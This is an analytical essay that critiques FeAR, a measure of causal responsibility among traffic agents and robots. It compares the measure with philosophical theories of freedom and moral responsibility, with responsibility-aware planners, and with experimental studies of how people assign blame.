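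The numbers look like shares because each row adds up to one. With two agents, the definitions guarantee this sum unless clipping interferes or car 2 would have had no safe actions anyway. Car 1's FeAR is the share of car 2's options that car 1 took away, and car 2's self-term is the share left. With no other agents present, both are shares of the same total. The sum is therefore not evidence that the method has divided responsibility correctly.

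In the U-turn scene, for example, the pedestrian's value of −0.1 and the robot's self-term of 1 add up to 0.9 after clipping. With three agents, the sum can differ from one even without clipping. When two simulated agents close in on a third from opposite sides, so that either alone would leave it no safe action, all three values are zero, which on this reading means that no agent has any share in the collision.

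The more serious problem is that car 2's behaviour has no effect on its share of its own collision, since neither FeAR nor the self-term depends on what the affected agent does. The values are still 0.5 and 0.5 if car 2 brakes as hard as it can, or if it accelerates away and there is no collision to divide. A driver who did everything possible to get away would therefore bear the same share of the damage to their own car as one who braked hard for no reason.

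Car 2's braking does affect how the method divides *car 1's* damage. Car 2 scores 0.2 there for braking lightly and −0.1 for accelerating away, and harder braking would presumably score more than 0.2. This would help if both cars always needed similar repairs. But if car 1 has a steel bumper and is undamaged, only the damage to car 2 is left to pay for, and how hard car 2 braked doesn't affect how that bill is divided.

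The self-term shows how much choice car 2 had left. This matters because it is harsh to blame a driver who had almost no options. But her share of responsibility should also depend on what she did with the options she had.

For moral responsibility, even the idea of a fixed total is doubtful. Braham and van Hees decline to assign amounts of it, and cite Michael Zimmerman's (1985) argument against treating it as shares of a fixed sum. If two people together push a third off a wall, it seems possible for each to be fully to blame, whereas an insurer dividing a repair bill has to make the shares add up to the total.

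### Does responsibility come before constraint?

The Delft argument moves from a restriction to a conclusion about who is responsible. Some philosophers of freedom would reverse this order. In *Constraints on freedom*, Miller (1983) holds that an obstacle makes someone unfree only if another agent is morally responsible for it. Otherwise the person is merely unable to do something. Huseynli (2023) calls this the responsibility view in *Bivalent Social Freedom*, a doctoral thesis that compares the main accounts.

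Hillel Steiner and Ian Carter hold what Huseynli calls the causality view. They argue that a person is unfree to do something if other people's actions prevent it, and that we can establish this without moral premises. Felix Oppenheim, another supporter of this view, replied to Miller in *'Constraints on freedom' as a descriptive concept* (1985).

Miller uses "morally responsible" to mean answerable, which need not mean blameworthy. As Huseynli describes his view, people are answerable for obstacles they create intentionally or negligently, even if they have a good justification, but not for obstacles they create by accident and could not have foreseen. When people merely fail to prevent or remove an obstacle, it makes someone else unfree only if they were obliged to act.

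The table applies these views to different ways Ana might get stuck in a room. The last column gives Ben's FeAR score if the baseline is what he was supposed to do and the time window is long enough for the door to matter.

| Why Ana can't leave | Miller | Steiner and Carter | Ben's FeAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben locks her in to annoy her | Unfree | Unfree | Positive |
| Ben is a prison guard and locks her in, as his job requires | Unfree | Unfree | Zero |
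| Ben presses a light switch, and a fault that nobody could have foreseen jams the lock | Merely unable | Unfree | Positive, unless he was supposed to press it |
| The wind slams the door, and Ben skips the round on which he should have let her out | Unfree | Merely unable | Positive |
| The wind slams the door, and nobody has a duty to check | Merely unable | Merely unable | Zero |

The best argument for Miller starts from the fact that people commonly treat obstacles that come from other people as a special category. Suppose a driver can't get home because the road is blocked. It makes no difference to her journey whether road workers or a landslide blocked it, and in purely causal terms the workers are just another part of nature. Miller can explain why people still treat the two cases differently. There is a presumption that people should not obstruct one another, so someone owes the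 driver a justification for the workers' barrier but not for the landslide. Steiner and Carter draw a similar line between people and nature, but Huseynli argues that causation alone gives them no reason to draw it there.

Miller can also give a sensible account of the guard who skips his round. If Ana spends the night in the room because of him, it seems odd to treat her situation the same as one in which nobody could have helped.

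The best argument for Steiner and Carter's causality view is that it lets people who disagree about morality agree about who is unfree. A socialist and a libertarian will probably disagree about what the rich owe to the poor. On Miller's view, they would have to settle that question before they could agree whether a failure to relieve poverty makes anyone unfree. Miller accepts this consequence and calls freedom "essentially contestable". On the causality view, the socialist and the libertarian could first agree on who prevents whom from doing what, and then argue about whether it is justified.

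Keeping morality out of the definition also stops people from winning political arguments by choosing their words. Huseynli points out that Murray Rothbard and Robert Nozick both define freedom in terms of libertarian rights, so an ideal libertarian society makes nobody unfree, even if its property owners lock people out. Miller avoids this by counting justified obstacles as constraints too. But once the definition includes responsibility, keeping justification out takes some care.

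If Miller is right, we can't find out who is responsible by first measuring who is constrained, because we have to know who is morally responsible before we can call anything a constraint. FeAR avoids strict circularity because it starts from a loss of options, which Miller would at that point call an inability, and infers *causal* responsibility, while his definition requires moral responsibility. But FeAR's baseline already includes a norm.

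Miller, Steiner and Carter agree that the prison guard makes Ana unfree, whether or not she deserves to be in prison. FeAR gives him a score of zero because its baseline is what he was supposed to do, and he did it. This kind of baseline makes FeAR more moralised than Miller's view and closer to Nozick's, on which rightful interference doesn't reduce anyone's freedom. To reach Steiner and Carter's conclusion with FeAR, an analyst could instead compare the guard's action with leaving the door open, whatever his job required.

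That would not remove the need for a baseline, however. Steiner and Carter can do without one partly because, at least as Huseynli describes them, they count acts but not omissions. That distinction is hard to make in traffic, where agents can't choose not to act, so a baseline has to replace it.

Causal claims about omissions have a similar problem. Braham and van Hees discuss a neighbour who promises to water a plant but forgets, and the plant dies. The plant would have lived if the neighbour had watered it, but it would also have lived if the Queen of England had. To avoid blaming the Queen, an analyst has to decide in advance whose behaviour is relevant. Braham and van Hees think that this choice reflects prior moral expectations, and that there is no normatively neutral way to judge responsibility.

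Huseynli proposes a compromise, arguing that people are answerable for all their actions, including effects they could not have foreseen. Unfreedom is then any inability that other people's actions cause, as Steiner and Carter would say, but it also has the moral significance Miller wanted, because someone can always be asked to answer for it. The man who jammed the lock by pressing a light switch would have to answer for it, though he could give the very good answer that nobody could have known.

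A positive FeAR score may support this modest notion of responsibility best. It would mean that the actor has something to explain. Someone without a positive score may also have something to explain, since the prison guard scores zero and Ana could still reasonably ask him why he locked the door.

### What moral responsibility adds

Braham and van Hees, whose article appeared in its final form in the journal *Mind* in 2012, set out three conditions for holding a person morally responsible for an outcome:

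- The person's conduct resulted from an autonomous choice.
- The conduct was a causal factor in the outcome.
- The person had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise.

They count a choice as autonomous as long as the person weighs up the alternatives, so someone who gives in to a threat still chooses autonomously. Any excuse comes from how bad the alternatives were. Most of the analysis is about what it means to have been able to do otherwise.

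**Avoidability.** Braham and van Hees imagine two snipers who shoot a victim at the same moment. The first could not have saved the victim, because the second would have fired anyway, but he could have avoided being a *cause* of the death by holding his fire. They define the *avoidance potential* of a choice as the number of situations in which it would not make the person a cause, counting only situations that could arise if the others act rationally. For the first sniper, the only situation that could arise is one in which the second shoots, so shooting has an avoidance potential of 0 and holding fire has one of 1. A person is morally responsible if their choice was a cause and a reasonable alternative had a higher avoidance potential, so the first sniper is responsible.

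George and colleagues take their avoidability principle from the same work, but they apply it to whether an agent could have prevented the event, rather than whether the agent could have avoided being a cause of it. In the example of the two vans reversing towards a cyclist, if the second driver was going to reverse anyway, the first could not have left the cyclist any room, so FeAR gives him zero. But he could have avoided being a cause of the cyclist's predicament by waiting, and on Braham and van Hees's definition he is morally responsible, which seems right.

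The same distinction applies to Locke's man. Suppose he had promised to be home by ten. He could not have kept the promise, but he could have tried the door, and then only the lock would have kept him there. In *Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, van Inwagen (2025) defends the principle that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if, on some occasion, they could have acted otherwise. It isn't obvious that this principle excuses the man, because he could have acted otherwise by trying the door, even though that would not have got him home. George and colleagues treat a lack of alternatives as reducing an agent's responsibility for its own trajectory. That is hard to accept in this case, because the man spent the evening as he wished.

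Another of Braham and van Hees's examples suggests that responsibility depends on fault as well as on whether the agent could have avoided being a cause. Joan would like to go to a wedding with two friends. One is going to a concert instead, and the other will go to the wedding only if all three do, so Joan and the second friend go to the cinema. Braham and van Hees think that Joan is not responsible for the fact that the three didn't go together. But she could have avoided being a cause of that fact by going to the wedding alone, much as the sniper could have held his fire, so the 2009 definition seems to make her responsible. The difference between the two cases is probably that shooting someone is wrong even if another person is about to do it, while going to the cinema isn't wrong.

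It is harder to find fault when people use up a shared resource. Suppose several herders each gain by grazing more cattle on a common pasture, and together they exhaust it, so none of them can graze any. There is nothing wrong with taking cattle to a pasture, but Braham and van Hees find fault in passing up a reasonable alternative. They hold a herder responsible if his herd belonged to some group of herds just large enough to exhaust the pasture and he could reasonably have restricted his grazing enough not to be a cause.

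What we can reasonably expect of people depends on what they would have to sacrifice or risk. Braham and van Hees don't expect a herder to keep all his cattle at home if his family would starve. Nor do they blame a driver who hands over his car to an armed carjacker, even if the carjacker then uses it in a robbery and people get hurt. The driver contributed to the robbery and could have refused, but nobody could reasonably demand that he risk his life. FeAR doesn't take such sacrifices or risks into account, so a driver who blocks a cycle lane at gunpoint gets the same score as one who blocks it to buy a coffee.

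To keep their model simple, Braham and van Hees assume that people know what would follow from every combination of choices and are unsure only of what others will do. Real drivers know much less, and a lorry driver may take away most of a cyclist's options without knowing she is there. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* explains that philosophers usually discuss the epistemic condition for moral responsibility in terms of awareness and foresight, and often treat these as a matter of true belief instead of knowledge. If the cyclist was in a blind spot that no mirror covered, the driver has a good excuse. If he would have seen her by looking in his mirror, his ignorance may itself be a fault, but the fault lies in what he did before he turned.

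A person can meet all of these conditions and still have done the right thing. Suppose a bus driver sees a child fall off a bicycle and stops across two lanes to shield her from the traffic. He knows that he is blocking a dozen other drivers, intends to block them, and could easily have driven on. If the baseline is to keep moving, he is assertive towards everyone behind him. On Miller's account, he has made those drivers unfree to pass and owes them a justification, which he can give by explaining that he was protecting the child.

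## Judging past encounters and choosing considerate actions

A positive score like the bus driver's gives us a reason to ask for an explanation. George and colleagues propose using FeAR in much this way, to find past encounters that should be examined more closely. They also want robots to use it when choosing their next move. In their 2025 paper, they try out both uses on a single simulated scene.

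### A near-gridlock with eight agents

At the centre of the scene, agents 3, 4, 5 and 6 cross each other's paths in a ring. If agent 4 stopped, agent 3 would run into it from the right, so agent 4 has to get out of agent 3's way. Likewise, agent 5 has to get out of agent 4's way, agent 6 out of agent 5's, and agent 3 out of agent 6's. If all four stopped or crawled to be safe, they would get stuck. Agents 1 and 2 move alongside agent 3 like members of a group, while agents 7 and 8 come towards agent 3 one behind the other, slowing down before they reach agent 4's path.

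The four central agents all speed up and cut across someone's path, so they look like the aggressive ones. With a baseline from the social force model, George and colleagues find the following pattern:

| Actor | Restricts | Makes room for |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 6 |
| Agent 4 | Agent 5 | Agent 3 |
| Agent 5 | Agent 6 | Agent 4 |
| Agent 6 | Agent 3 | Agent 5 |

George and colleagues say this ring of courtesy helps avoid a gridlock, and think it would be naive to call the four agents assertive. That seems only partly right, because each agent scores as assertive towards one neighbour. Whether an agent gives more room than it takes depends on the sizes of its two scores, but the paper's argument relies on their signs. The scores also cover a single time window, while a gridlock takes longer to develop.

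Among the agents outside the ring, agent 7 restricts agent 8 behind it by slowing down, even though slowing down looks cautious. Agents 1, 2 and 3 move in almost the same way, but agent 1 is assertive towards agent 7, agent 2 is neutral and agent 3 is courteous. All three make room for agent 6, agent 3 the most and agent 1 the least. George and colleagues infer that agent 1 has more causal responsibility than agent 3 for what agents 6 and 7 do. For agent 6, this ranking seems reversed, because agent 3 changed agent 6's options more, although for the better.

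### Reading the scores as a graph

Eight agents produce 56 pairwise scores, which are hard to take in as a table, so George and colleagues draw the largest ones as a directed graph. Each node is an agent, and each arrow points from an actor to the agent it affects. In the ring, the restrictions run from agent 3 to 4 to 5 to 6 and back to 3, and the courtesies run in the opposite direction.

The arrows can't be read as a chain of causes, because each score holds everyone else's actions fixed. Arrows from 3 to 4 and from 4 to 5 don't imply that 3 restricts 5. A missing arrow doesn't prove a lack of influence either. For example, neither of the two van drivers who trapped a cyclist in a corner would have an arrow to the cyclist. George and colleagues (2026) address this by letting an arrow start from a group.

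### Flagging encounters for review

George and colleagues suggest computing FeAR for a large set of recorded traffic encounters and flagging the high values. Experts or software could then check what the people involved knew and intended, and what the law required. To compute FeAR, an analyst would work out each agent's acceleration from its recorded path, choose a baseline action for it, and repeat this for each time window.

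Flagging encounters for human review is probably the most promising use of the measure, since a wrong flag takes up some of a reviewer's time and nobody is blamed because of a score alone. Missed encounters are a bigger worry. Taking away someone's only move scores 1, while taking 15 moves from someone who would have had 17 scores 0.88. A crowded station exit could therefore fill the list with ordinary jostling, and a driver who has been tailgating at a steady speed would never appear on it if the baseline were constant velocity. It would help to flag any encounter that leaves someone with very few safe moves, whatever the scores, and to check a random sample of the rest.

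The 2026 paper on groups recommends a similar shortlist and also suggests looking for places where agents often restrict others jointly. Avoiding such restrictions takes coordination, so George and colleagues think these places might need barriers, roundabouts, traffic signals or better driver training. They also caution that their results are a limited guide to real traffic, because they come from a grid world whose agents don't adapt.

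### Scoring the next move

For the forward-looking use, George and colleagues return to the eight-agent scene and choose an action for agent 3:

1. Predict what every other agent will do in the next time window.
2. List agent 3's possible accelerations and discard those that would end in a collision.
3. For each remaining acceleration, calculate agent 3's FeAR towards every other agent.
4. Combine those scores into one number and choose the acceleration for which it is lowest.

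In the simulation, agent 3 predicts everyone correctly, which no real robot can do. However, the robot's score towards a pedestrian doesn't depend on what that pedestrian does, so a robot alone with one pedestrian could carry out the third step without predicting her movements, though it would still need to predict them to avoid bumping into her. A more serious simplification is that the predictions stay the same whatever agent 3 does. In reality, someone who sees a robot speed up may stop, which changes the options of the people behind.

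The second step is essential because even correct scores can favor an action that ends in a crash. Elsewhere in the same paper, an agent between two others can either brake and hit the one behind or accelerate hard and hit the one crossing in front. George and colleagues call accelerating the "socially optimal" choice of the two because it makes room for the agent behind (−0.1) and only slightly restricts the one in front.

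Most of agent 3's actions help some agents and restrict others, so the choice of action depends on how the fourth step combines the scores. George and colleagues try the mean, the highest score (for the agent that agent 3 treats worst), the lowest score (for the agent it treats best), and the number of agents that agent 3 restricts or makes room for. They find that these rules can lead to very different actions.

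An example with made-up values shows why. A robot shares a path with a pedestrian and a cyclist. Each one's possible accelerations are divided into cells, which are small ranges of similar accelerations. If the robot takes its baseline action, the pedestrian has 10 safe cells and the cyclist has 40.

| Robot's action | FeAR towards pedestrian | FeAR towards cyclist | Mean | Highest | Lowest | Agents restricted |
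|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow down | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Speed up | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 1 |
| Swerve | −0.8 | 0.7 | −0.05 | 0.7 | −0.8 | 1 |

A robot speeds up if it minimizes the mean restriction it places on other agents, slows down if it protects the agent it restricts most, and swerves if it considers only the agent it restricts least. Counting the restricted agents doesn't distinguish slowing down from the baseline.

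Under the *mean*, a large favour to the pedestrian can offset a smaller loss to the cyclist, who may not agree that it does. The mean also averages shares instead of numbers of options. Speeding up gives the pedestrian 6 more cells and takes 8 from the cyclist, so it is courteous by this measure even though the two have fewer options in total.

George and colleagues don't mention one consequence of the *worst-treated* rule. The baseline action scores zero towards everyone, so if the robot can take it without a collision, the action it chooses can't score above zero towards anyone. This means the robot will never restrict anyone more than its baseline action would. But in a crowd there may be no action that makes room for everybody, and the robot would then usually stick to its baseline. It wouldn't free a trapped pedestrian if doing so took away 1 of a cyclist's 40 cells.

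George and colleagues call this rule Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, who thought inequalities should benefit the worst off. The comparison is loose, because the rule protects whoever loses the largest share of their options, not whoever has the fewest left. A cyclist who drops from 40 cells to 36 takes priority over a pedestrian who stays at 2. Heitzig and Potham's objective, which gives more weight to whoever has the least power, is closer to Rawls's principle.

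The *best-treated* rule is hard to defend in general, since an agent following it would block any number of people to do one person a big favour. It might suit a robot making way for an ambulance, but giving the ambulance extra weight would be better.

These rules also don't account for whether the robot makes progress toward its goal. George and colleagues suggest adding FeAR to a planner's cost function, the formula it uses to weigh aims such as safety and efficiency against each other. Someone then has to decide how many seconds of delay to the robot count as much as one lost option for a pedestrian.

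### Giving way and sharing risk

George and colleagues compare their method with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and with other ways of building "responsible" driving into planners. Cosner and colleagues (2023) and Remy and colleagues (2024) use control barrier functions, mathematical conditions that keep a controlled system out of unsafe states. When two cars are heading for the same spot, either could avoid a crash by giving way, and the method learns from data which one should depart further from its preferred path. George and colleagues describe an agent that departs further and makes room as acting more responsibly.

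This use of "responsible" is almost the opposite of George and colleagues' use. In the learned model, a pedestrian who slows down for a robot takes on most of the responsibility, whereas under FeAR she is courteous and less causally responsible. George and colleagues object that the learned model doesn't use a philosophical notion of responsibility, so we can't use it to judge who was responsible in a past encounter. A more practical objection is that the model may learn bad habits. If the drivers in the data never give way to cyclists, it will learn that cyclists should give way. Training such models on FeAR scores, as George and colleagues propose, would help with this only if the baseline was already fair to cyclists.

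Geisslinger and colleagues (2023) designed a planner that spreads collision risk evenly among road users. According to George and colleagues, it uses *reachable sets*, which contain all the places a road user could get to within physical limits and traffic rules. If a cyclist and a car collide inside the cyclist's reachable set, the driver bears more of the responsibility.

Calculating the risk requires a model of how likely people are to take different actions, which FeAR does not need. George and colleagues say this planner could include FeAR in its cost function.

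### Working back from a crash

Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Who is Responsible?*, start from a recorded safety violation, such as a collision, and ask who could have prevented it. They tested their method on three cases from the US road safety agency, which they recreated in a driving simulator. For every moment before the violation and every possible group of road users, the method does the following:

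1. Start from the situation as it was at that moment.
2. Let the members of the group take the safest action available, while everyone else does what they actually did.
3. From the next moment on, let everybody do whatever makes a violation least likely.
4. Calculate the probability that it happens anyway.

The Shapley value then divides responsibility according to how much each road user's safer action would have lowered that probability.

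The third step has the odd consequence of putting responsibility on the last moments when someone could still have prevented the crash. Suppose both cars were racing towards the junction five seconds earlier, but either could still have stopped in time with certainty. If everyone behaves as safely as possible from then on, the probability of a crash is zero whoever belongs to the group, so nobody gets any responsibility for the racing. Focusing on those last moments may help an engineer find a fault in an emergency braking system, but it seems too lenient on the drivers.

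Mu and Najib (2026) divide responsibility in a similar way and also use it to study future choices. Their agents weigh a reward, such as a shorter journey, against the responsibility they would bear for a collision. The paper gives a method for finding Nash equilibria, combinations of strategies where no agent would do better by changing only its own strategy.

Their example of two cars at an icy junction, where car 1 has the more reliable brakes, shows how this could go wrong. Suppose driving on is worth 1 point to each car, and each pays a penalty of 5 points times its share of responsibility. (These points are invented, and they ignore the cost of the crash itself.)

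| | Share for driving on | Penalty | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1, if car 2 brakes | 0.48 | 2.4 | Brake |
| Car 1, if car 2 drives on | 0.64 | 3.2 | Brake |
| Car 2, if car 1 brakes | 0.08 | 0.4 | Drive on |

Car 1 therefore brakes and car 2 drives on. The probability of a crash is 0.2, whereas it would have been 0.12 if both had braked. The penalty is too small to make car 2 brake, because its brakes are so unlikely to work that using them would have made little difference. Car 2 would brake only if the penalty exceeded 12.5 points times the share.

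### How people judge agents that help or block

The three FeAR papers test the measure on constructed cases and simulations, and rely on their authors' intuitions about who is responsible. In *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg asked participants to judge similar scenes. In a grid world, a red agent tries to reach a star before time runs out, and a blue agent tries to help or hinder it. Only blue can move boxes. Separate groups rated, from 0 to 100, what blue intended, whether red would have succeeded if blue hadn't been there, and how responsible blue was for the outcome.

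The study builds on two experiments from *A computational model of responsibility judgments from counterfactual simulations and intention inferences* (Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg, 2023). *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models* (2023), which showed AI models material from the group's earlier work, describes 24 scenes and 50 people for each of two questions. In the newer study, 50 people rated responsibility in each of the first two experiments.

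Wu and colleagues modelled those ratings with a simple formula:

Responsibility = constant + b × Intention + c × Difference made

"Intention" is how sure people were that blue intended the outcome, and "difference made" is how sure they were that the outcome would have been different without blue. In the first experiment, red headed for the star. In the second, red tried to infer what blue intended, and blue could mislead it.

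| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on intention (b) | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| Weight on difference made (c) | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Correlation with ratings, both factors | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Correlation, intention only | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Correlation, difference made only | 0.68 | 0.86 |

Both factors mattered in both experiments, but the combined formula was the best fit for 30 of the 50 people in the first experiment and only 14 in the second, where one factor alone fitted most people's ratings better. The correlations are also slightly less impressive than they look, because the formula uses other participants' average ratings of intention and difference made, so they mainly show that people's judgements are consistent with one another.

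FeAR deliberately leaves out intention, so it can't be expected to reproduce these ratings. The ratings also differed between two scenes in which blue deliberately blocked red's way and red failed. Participants held blue more responsible when red would otherwise have reached the star than when it would have failed anyway. FeAR would give blue the same score in both scenes if blue removed the same share of red's safe moves.

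This doesn't refute FeAR, which is meant to measure responsibility for a trajectory, not for reaching a star. Wu and colleagues also compared blue's behaviour with blue's absence, whereas FeAR compares it with a baseline action. But their results count against using FeAR to predict how much responsibility people will assign someone for an outcome. A better test of FeAR would keep the outcome and blue's apparent intention the same, and vary how many routes blue blocks that red was never going to use. If people's responsibility ratings rose with the number of blocked routes, that would support the idea that they care about lost options in themselves.

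The second experiment also included the kind of influence that FeAR does not capture. In one scene, blue moved to a box and picked it up, as if to clear the way, but then left it where it was. Red had to turn back and failed to reach the star. Participants recognized the trick, and one wrote that blue had lured red into a false sense that it would get help.

A third experiment was about the responsibility of the affected agent. The same pair of agents met twice in the same place, and red always failed the second time. Some participants saw both meetings and others saw only the second.

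| Mean responsibility for the second failure | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Saw only the second meeting | 44.0 | 59.5 |
| Saw both meetings | 72.7 | 49.9 |

People who knew that red had met blue before thought red should have known better, so they held blue less responsible. FeAR would give blue the same score with or without the earlier meeting, since the second meeting was identical in both cases. It isn't obvious that a measure should follow people's judgements here, because similar reasoning contributes to victim blaming, as Wu and colleagues point out.

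### Blame for crashes that drivers could hardly avoid

The same doubt arises about cars that drive themselves most of the time but rely on a human to take over in an emergency. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, recruited 250 people with driving licences for an online experiment and excluded 12 who failed attention checks. (Two of the researchers also worked on FeAR.) Each participant read one of five stories in which such a car had driven well for a long time, then suddenly signalled its driver to take over. The driver did not, and the car crashed.

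In one story the driver had been paying full attention. In the others the driver was distracted, briefly or for longer, either by choice (looking for a podcast or reading the news) or because their mind had wandered. On 100-point scales, participants rated how aware the driver was, how able the driver was to take control, and how responsible the driver, the car and its manufacturer were.

Participants rated distracted drivers about 31 points less aware than attentive ones, and less aware drivers as less able to take control. But being less able to take control did not significantly affect how responsible participants held the driver. In the statistical model, responsibility was about 65 points lower for the car than for the driver, and 56 points lower for the manufacturer. Distracted drivers were rated about 10 points more responsible than attentive ones, though this estimate is imprecise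 (99% confidence interval 0.3 to 21.5). Whether the driver had chosen the distraction made no significant difference, and blame didn't shift to the manufacturer when the driver was less able to act.

The results come from short hypothetical stories, and 201 of the 250 people recruited had rarely or never driven a partly automated car. The question about responsibility was deliberately broad, so participants could have had legal, causal, moral or role responsibility in mind. Many gave reasons that fit role responsibility, such as that the driver had agreed to supervise the car and should have known it could fail.

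Beckers and colleagues think participants blamed drivers too much, given that people are bad at supervising a machine that nearly always works. They argue that some of the responsibility should shift to the manufacturer when automation makes a driver less able to take control. This is persuasive for a driver whose mind wandered, but less so for one who decided to read the news. A measure that reproduced the participants' ratings would give both drivers similar scores.

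FeAR would not distinguish them either, because it counts the same safe movements whether or not the driver is paying attention.
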